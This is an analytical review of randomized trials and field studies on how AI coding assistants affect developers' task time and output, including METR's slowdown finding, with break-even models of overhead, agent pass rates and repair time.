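Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked professional developers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. According to GitHub's *Research*, all 95 developers already knew JavaScript, and an automatic test suite graded their programs. Those with Copilot averaged 71 minutes and the others 161, a saving of 56 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 21 to 89 percent, so the true saving could be much smaller or larger. Most of the authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

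Google ran a similar trial with 96 of its own engineers in the summer of 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that three AI features shortened the time spent on a more demanding task. The task was a C++ server that records data, chosen because it was something a Google engineer might really have to do. The team simplified it until three people in a row could finish in under 90 minutes without help, according to *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, Murillo and colleagues, 2025). The clock ran until the engineer had built and tested the code.

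The engineers with AI were about 21 percent faster, after adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and earlier use of AI. But the confidence interval is wide, and *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) notes that the adjustment weakened the result's statistical significance.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, is the largest of the three studies and looked at ordinary work. It combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Each company gave an autocomplete tool to a random subset of its developers before the rest. According to MIT Sloan, the tool was Copilot, and the companies designed and ran the experiments while the researchers analysed the data. Developers with the tool completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage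 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent.

The researchers counted things like pull requests and commits, and did not time those tasks. If the developers' hours and the size of their tasks stayed the same, 26 percent more tasks would mean 21 percent less time on each, because 1 ÷ 1.26 is 0.79. That would match Google's estimate almost exactly, but we don't know that either condition held.

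Some smaller studies from the same period were less encouraging. Paradis and colleagues describe one in which 24 participants enjoyed using Copilot but were no more likely to complete their tasks with it.

### When the AI can do the whole task

METR's researchers thought AI might save a lot of time on unfamiliar code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a related case. They gave 52 experienced programmers two short tasks using a library unfamiliar to them, Trio, which lets Python programs run several operations at once. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct answers to both tasks if asked.

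The model would have scored close to 100 percent on a benchmark made of these two tasks. Yet Anthropic, where the research took place, reports average times of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). These figures imply an interval from roughly a 25 percent speedup to a 10 percent slowdown, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect as large as Google's. It probably also understates the benefit a little, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

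Some participants spent a lot of time talking to the assistant, and one spent 11 minutes composing questions. Only about two thirds of them asked it to write any code. The four who had it write everything were the fastest group, averaging 19.5 minutes, while the four who kept asking it to debug or check their code averaged 31 minutes. People chose these approaches themselves, so the gap may partly reflect differences among the participants.

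In an earlier pilot with 20 people, though, the AI group was significantly faster, and 90 percent of them finished both tasks, compared with 60 percent of the others. Screen recordings showed that people without AI were getting stuck on basic Python syntax, such as how to format text. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone in the main study hints about this syntax, and most of the AI group's advantage disappeared. Twenty people is too few to be sure why, but the result fits the pattern in METR's trial, where AI did better on tasks that required developers to look something up.

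In a quiz afterwards, people who had used AI scored 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who had not. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found something similar with an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web game resembling tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but understood their own code much less well. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group did not do much better, even though it started from more complete programs. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether using the agent is better than working by hand. Maintainers who return to the same code for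 years have more reason to care about the second task than the first.

### More code without quicker tasks

Studies of developers' everyday output usually count commits or pull requests, and some of the increases are very large. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

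| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

AI appears to have nearly tripled these developers' productivity when measured by commits, but to have raised it by 30 percent when measured by releases. Neither measures time per task, and the number of releases can stay the same even if a team puts more into each one.

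Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of:

growth = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily that output can replace human effort. The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half (an illustrative value), doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent, because people still have to deal with the code.

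Time per task can even go up while the counts rise. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and each task takes four hours, two writing code and two testing and revising it. AI halves the writing time, but its code needs an extra 1.2 hours of testing and revision, so each task now takes 4.2 hours, 5 percent longer than before. If the developer also starts splitting each task into two pull requests, the weekly count rises from 10 to 19. Working longer hours or leaving more repairs to reviewers, whose time doesn't appear in the developer's record, would also raise the count.

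In Hua's study of the Fable 5 ban, developers each opened about five pull requests a day, with or without the better model. METR's tasks averaged two hours, so five of them would take ten hours. Most of the pull requests in Hua's study were presumably much smaller jobs, or jobs that agents did with little supervision.

Typing is an even looser measure. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that the number of characters AI users typed grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. More typing could mean more finished work or more rewriting.

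*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025), a study of Cursor, is closer to METR's trial because it covers open-source projects and the editor most of METR's participants used. The researchers searched project histories for Cursor's settings files to find when 806 projects adopted it, then compared them with similar projects that had not. The rise in output lasted only about two months, but the added complexity remained, so a shorter study would have found mostly the benefit.

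The study can't show whether the extra complexity slowed later tasks, because it had no data on working hours. A settings file shows only that someone on a project had set up Cursor, not how many contributors used it.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table leaves out the student experiment, which had no group without AI.

| Task | People and tool | Effect of AI (95% interval) | Familiarity with the code | Quality standard |
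|---|---|---|---|---|
| New web server in JavaScript | 95 professionals, Copilot autocomplete | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) | None, since the program was new | Automatic tests |
| Data-recording server in C++ | 96 Google engineers, three AI features | About 21% faster (wide interval) | New task in the company's own systems | Code built and tested |
| Ordinary work at three companies | 4,867 developers, Copilot autocomplete | 26% more completed tasks (6% to 46% more) | Probably high | Each company's usual practice |
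| Two exercises with a new library | 52 programmers, GPT-4o chat assistant | About 8% less time (roughly 25% less to 10% more) | None with the library | Working code within 35 minutes |
| METR's first trial | 16 maintainers and contributors, mostly Cursor with Claude | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) | Very high | Review by the project |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the first row and the last, because the two intervals are far apart. Better models can't explain it either, since the oldest and weakest tool in the table produced the largest speedup.

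Familiarity with the code fits those two rows well. The web server didn't exist yet, so nobody had expert knowledge of it, whereas METR's developers had worked on their projects for years. But the rows in between don't follow the pattern. People who had never used Trio gained little from AI, and company developers, who presumably knew much of their own code, still completed more tasks with AI.

Comparisons within the studies are more useful, though they seem to conflict. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among junior developers and recent hires, while at Google, more senior engineers seemed to gain more. Both findings could be right if general skill helps people use AI but knowing a particular codebase reduces how much AI can help. Google's senior engineers were skilled, but the task was new to them. This explanation is a guess, and the Google result comes from subgroups of a 96-person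 trial. The less experienced developers at the three companies also adopted the tool at higher rates, which alone could explain their larger gains.

As in METR's trial, the effect of task type is hard to separate from the effect of familiarity. A new web server is unfamiliar to everyone, but it is also a clearly defined and very common kind of program. The Trio experiment suggests that suitable tasks alone don't guarantee a speedup. The model could complete both exercises, but asking it questions took up much of the time people might have saved.

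Looser quality standards should also make AI look faster, because developers can skip some of the checking and finishing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when people trust AI too much:

net time lost = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

κ is the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there, and m is how many times too much the person trusts the AI. Suppose finding a mistake takes 10 minutes and the AI makes three times as many mistakes as its user believes. The user spends 11 minutes less on checking, which looks like a saving, but the mistakes that slip through cost another 20 minutes later, for a net loss of 9.

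None of the experiments in the table randomly varied the quality standard, so we can't say how much of the difference it explains. The company experiments are evidence against a simple version of the argument, because those developers had to meet their employers' usual standards and still completed more tasks. But that result measures only the number of tasks, and the developers could have been submitting smaller pieces of work.

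These problems affect the whole field. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. Even studies of completion time could usually be compared only on whether AI made people faster or slower, not on how much. The 27 studies explicitly about productivity discussed 44 factors that might have influenced their results, but 21 of those came from METR's paper alone, and the typical study discussed one. Results based on opinions were also more positive than those based on objective measurements. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes newer field experiments as split between those that found no significant change in merged pull requests and those that found a significant increase.

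A much larger trial could separate some of these explanations. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to work without AI, with a weaker Claude model or with a choice of models including stronger ones. Each person was meant to spend seven hours on 14 tasks in an internal application whose code had never been public. Half of the tasks came as precise specifications and half as interviews with a non-technical colleague, which tests whether AI helps less when the requirements are messy. In METR's repeat trial, some developers stayed away to avoid working without AI. The company prevented this by removing everyone's existing AI tools without announcing it.

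The researchers also planned to have the models attempt every task alone. That would give a benchmark score and a measure of uplift for the same tasks, which none of the other experiments provides. The trial took place in August 2026, and its public registration lists no results. The results may understate AI's effect on everyday work, because the researchers removed every task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt. The trial uses hidden tests to grade the code, so it won't show how much more work the code would need before a maintainer accepted it.

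## How much of the gap each explanation can account for

METR offered three ways to reconcile the slowdown with the benchmark scores when it published its trial in July 2025. The trial might understate what AI can do, benchmarks and users' stories might overstate it, or all of them might be right about different kinds of work. More than one of these explanations can be true, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how much of the gap each could account for.

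### The best case for each reading

The trial may understate what AI can do. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, points out that METR puts a lot of effort and computation into getting good results from models on its benchmarks, and that Cursor may not have got as much out of them. The estimated slowdown is also sensitive to the method of analysis. *Counting the Bandages* reanalysed the trial with a method meant for small groups of developers and got an interval for the slowdown from just below zero to 42 percent. Another reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at only 66 to 79 percent.

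The repeat trial pointed towards a speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusted the trial's results for the tasks and developers the trial probably missed, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and got a speedup of 20 percent. But the repeat trial tested later tools, so its result doesn't show that the first trial was wrong about the tools of early 2025.

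The best evidence that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities is that maintainers rejected much of the code that had passed SWE-bench. METR adds that this overstatement is hard to avoid, because a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the tasks AI companies use to train their models. Users' own reports can also overstate AI's benefits, since the developers in the trial thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down.

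Still, an inflated score can't produce a slowdown by itself, because developers also have to keep using AI when it doesn't help.

The third explanation is that AI helps with some work and hinders other work, and that the trial mostly sampled work that AI hinders. Becker thought AI had helped him on smaller projects that he knew less well. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey, engineers said that much of their use of coding agents was for work in unfamiliar code or technologies, or for tasks they would otherwise have put off. If this explanation is right, many of the enthusiastic stories come from the kinds of work that the trial left out.

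We can't tell from the trial's average how common such work was, even among the trial's own tasks. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so *Counting the Bandages* could establish only that AI helped on somewhere between 3 and 82 percent of the tasks.

### A break-even model

The model below is an illustration and does not describe what the developers actually did. In it, a developer gives a task to an AI agent and checks the result. If the code basically works, the developer finishes it, and if not, they do the whole task by hand.

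expected time with AI = c + p × f + (1 − p) × T

T is the time the task takes without AI, p is the chance that the agent's code works, and f is the time needed to finish working code. The overhead, c, is the time spent prompting, waiting and checking, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Rearranging the formula shows that AI saves time only if:

c < p × (T − f)

OpenAI used a similar calculation in *GDPval* (2025), its benchmark of professional work. It added up the model's running time, the time an expert needs to review the output, and the time to do the work by hand when the output isn't good enough. According to *Counting the Bandages*, OpenAI had announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With the expert's time included, GPT-5's speedup was between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

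METR's test of an agent on 18 of the trial's tasks provides three of the four inputs. The tasks had taken developers an average of 78 minutes, the agent's code passed the tests 38 percent of the time, and METR estimated that passing code needed 26 minutes of repair. The developer therefore breaks even when the overhead is 0.38 × (78 − 26), or about 20 minutes per task. An overhead of about 35 minutes would make the developer 19 percent slower.

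That figure is uncertain even if the model is right. METR's confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 19 to 57 percent, which puts the required overhead between 25 and 44 minutes. The size of the slowdown also depends on how times are averaged. METR's 19 percent slowdown compares times as ratios, but the model adds up minutes. *Counting the Bandages* found that AI raised total time by 24 percent after the same adjustment for forecasts, and matching that increase would take 38 minutes of overhead.

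### Dividing up the gap

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62 percent on SWE-bench Verified. If it had been able to do the same share of developers' work, and using it took no time, developers would have saved 62 percent of their time. The table starts with that estimate and adds one correction at a time.

| Assumption | Change in time with AI | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes 62% of tasks at no cost to the developer | −62% | |
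| Each task also takes 35 minutes of overhead | −18% | 44 points |
| The agent's code passes on only 38% of tasks | +6% | 24 points |
| Passing code needs 26 minutes of repair | +19% | 13 points |

The split between the last two steps depends on their order. If the repairs are counted first, they add 21 points and the lower pass rate adds 16. In either order, the two together account for 37 of the 81 points, and overhead accounts for the other 44.

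Without any overhead, AI would still save 25 percent of the developers' time after accounting for the lower pass rate and the repairs, close to the 24 percent they forecast. The match could easily be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the developers judged the quality of the code correctly and forgot to count the time it takes to get it.

Overhead also has the least evidence of any input, because the 35 minutes is just the value that makes the model reproduce the slowdown. The trial's recordings account for only about 12 of those minutes, which developers spent waiting for AI and reviewing or cleaning up its output, and the model already counts the cleanup as repair. Either at least 23 minutes came from something else, such as prompting, idle time, or second and third attempts, or one of the other inputs is wrong.

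### A developer who is new to the project

The next table changes the inputs separately and then combines a few of the changes. The newcomer's four hours is an invented figure.

| Case | T (min) | p | f (min) | c (min) | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer, early 2025 | 78 | 38% | 26 | 35 | +19% |
| Passing code needs no repair | 78 | 38% | 0 | 35 | +6% |
| Half the overhead | 78 | 38% | 26 | 17 | −3% |
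| Newcomer | 240 | 38% | 26 | 35 | −19% |
| Newcomer with slower repairs | 240 | 38% | 80 | 35 | −11% |
| More reliable agent | 78 | 80% | 26 | 35 | −9% |
| Agent whose code always passes | 78 | 100% | 26 | 35 | −22% |
| More reliable agent, half the overhead | 78 | 80% | 26 | 17 | −31% |

Changing only the time the developer would need without AI can turn a 19 percent slowdown into a 19 percent speedup. AI would neither save nor add time for a developer who would need about 117 minutes without it, one and a half times as long as the maintainer. METR's contractors typically needed about 80 minutes more than maintainers on the same issues. Adding that to the maintainer's 78 minutes gives 158 minutes, and a newcomer who needed that long without AI would save 10 percent of the time by using it.

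These results depend on why the task takes longer. If the newcomer's repairs slow down in proportion to everything else, to 80 minutes, the saving falls from 19 to 11 percent. If prompting and checking slow down in proportion too, the newcomer ends up 19 percent slower with AI, just like the maintainer. So familiarity explains the gap only if AI saves a newcomer more time in learning the code than it adds in checking code they don't understand. In the experiment with the unfamiliar Trio library, people with AI were only about 8 percent faster, which suggests that AI may not save newcomers that much time.

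Longer tasks alone don't make AI worthwhile either. If overhead and repair time were fixed, the model would predict a speedup for *maintainers* on four-hour tasks. But *Counting the Bandages* found little sign that the slowdown changed with the forecast length of the task. Even at the end of the interval most favourable to AI, moving from a 78-minute task to a four-hour one would reduce the slowdown only from 19 percent to about 5 percent. So overhead and repair time probably grow with the size of the task.

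### What better agents change

Raising the agent's pass rate from 38 to 80 percent turns the maintainer's slowdown into a 9 percent speedup. But even an agent that always passed the tests would save only 22 percent of the time if the developer still spent 35 minutes on overhead and 26 on repairs. Most of an expert's potential gain comes from reducing the time spent on those two tasks.

A more reliable agent should reduce the time developers spend checking its work. Becker suggests that they might need 95 to 99 percent reliability before they could accept code without much checking. At 20, 50 or 80 percent, they still have to inspect everything. He offered this as a possible explanation, and the trial didn't measure a threshold.

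*Counting the Bandages* gives a formula for how much checking is worthwhile:

checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q₀)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find a mistake, q is the share of outputs with a mistake, and q₀ is the rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In the paper's example, finding a mistake takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and a missed mistake takes up 10 hours later, so q₀ is about 0.85 percent. The best checking time is then about 21 minutes for an agent that fails 62 percent of the time, 16 minutes for one that fails 20 percent, and 9 minutes for one that fails 5 percent.

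On these assumptions, raising the benchmark score from 38 to 80 percent saves only 5 minutes of checking. Making mistakes less harmful or adding good automatic checks would save more time. A maintainer of a widely used library has good reason to keep checking long after someone building a prototype has stopped, so the same agent can speed up work on the prototype without speeding up work on the library.

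The overhead persists with newer agents. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 21 percent of respondents described overhead from prompting and steering agents, and 18 percent described overhead from verifying the output. One said that beyond some point, prompting and reviewing take more time than the AI saves.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats failed attempts as worthless, but METR's estimates imply that repairing one would take about 48 minutes, which is less than starting again. If developers had repaired every failed attempt, at 48 minutes each, the model's 19 percent slowdown would become a 5 percent speedup. But those estimates may be too low, and developers often can't tell whether a failed attempt is nearly right.

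The developer in the model also uses AI on every task. With 35 minutes of overhead, the 62 percent of attempts that fail waste an average of 21 minutes across all tasks. A developer who could predict which attempts would succeed and used AI only for those would be about 8 percent faster instead of 19 percent slower. No one can predict this perfectly, but the difference shows how much poor choices about when to use AI could matter. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks where developers had expected the largest savings.

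The simple model also assumes that an agent works alone and returns one finished attempt. In the trial, developers used Cursor's agent on 55 percent of the tasks that allowed AI and its chat on 48 percent. They could ask a question, accept one function and write the rest themselves, or correct the model halfway through. This could raise the success rate, but every correction takes time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a fuller model with partial delegation, several rounds of checking and mistaken beliefs about the AI's reliability. It shows that several rounds can be treated as one by adjusting the effort of checking and the chance of catching mistakes. The simple model can therefore handle repeated prompting, but results from an agent making one attempt alone are a poor source for its inputs.

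An average also doesn't capture how tasks affect one another. In Becker's example, AI can do the first part of a job faster but can't do the second. If the second part requires knowing how the first was done, the developer has to study the AI's work before continuing, and doing both by hand may be quicker.

Parallel work would make AI look better, but it would have made little difference in the trial, where waiting took only 4 percent of the time. Counting the time AI use takes from other people would make AI look worse. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* notes that its respondents' estimates of time saved don't include the time they spend on colleagues' AI-generated material, and the model also leaves out reviewers' time.

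### Comparing the cases

The studies differ in who does the work and who judges it, as well as in how well the developer knows the code.

| Case | Who does the work | Who judges it | Standard | Familiarity with the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | Software | Hidden tests pass | No developer, but the model may remember the project | 62% solved |
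| METR's time-horizon tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | Software | Each task's scoring rule | The people timed were new to the tasks | 50% success at 59 minutes |
| Review of code that passed SWE-bench | Five models alone | Project maintainers | Mergeable, ignoring missing tests | The reviewers knew the projects | About 58% of passing code accepted, after adjustment |
| Retry of 18 trial tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | Software, then METR staff | Tests pass, then mergeable | The reviewers were outsiders | 38% passed, 0 of 15 mergeable |
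| METR's first trial | 16 maintainers and contributors, with AI allowed or not | Other project developers | The project's normal review | About five years on the project | 19% more time |
| METR's repeat trial | 57 open-source developers, with AI allowed or not | No separate judge of quality | Usual practice, which sometimes differed with AI | Their own projects, some of them new | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones |
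| Copilot web server | 95 professionals, with or without AI | Software | Tests pass | None, since the program was new | 56% less time |
| Three-company experiments | 4,867 employees, with or without AI | No separate judge of quality | Each company's usual practice | Probably high | 26% more tasks completed |

Most pairs of rows differ in several columns, so comparing them doesn't show which column explains the difference in their results. The third and fourth rows are more informative because each reports results for the same code under two standards. So the explanation with the most direct evidence is that code can pass tests without being good enough to merge. The time a developer needs to fix such code is less certain, since METR's repair estimates were rough.

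Only half of the familiarity explanation has direct evidence. METR timed contractors and maintainers on the same issues and found that the contractors took much longer. General inexperience is an unlikely reason, because the people METR timed on its benchmark tasks needed a degree from a leading university or more than three years of relevant experience, and had to pass a qualifying task, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). But METR didn't time both groups with AI, so the effect of familiarity on the time AI saves is only inferred. The trial's finding that AI did worse on familiar tasks supports this inference, though those tasks may also have been harder for the models.

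METR measured the developers' overoptimism directly. We can only infer that it led them to overuse AI, but the inference is fairly strong because they were free to stop using it. The screen recordings show the time spent waiting and reviewing, but most of the remaining overhead in the model is a guess. The evidence for the loss of context between tasks is mainly Becker's judgement.

It is also unclear whether the trial understated what the same models could have done with better tools or more skilled users, because the developers in METR's repeat trial had newer models as well as newer tools.

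Some of the missing numbers may already exist. METR asked the maintainers who reviewed the SWE-bench patches to record how long each review took and estimate how long they would need to write the change from scratch. METR's report gives neither figure, but together they could be used to estimate T and part of c for the same code.
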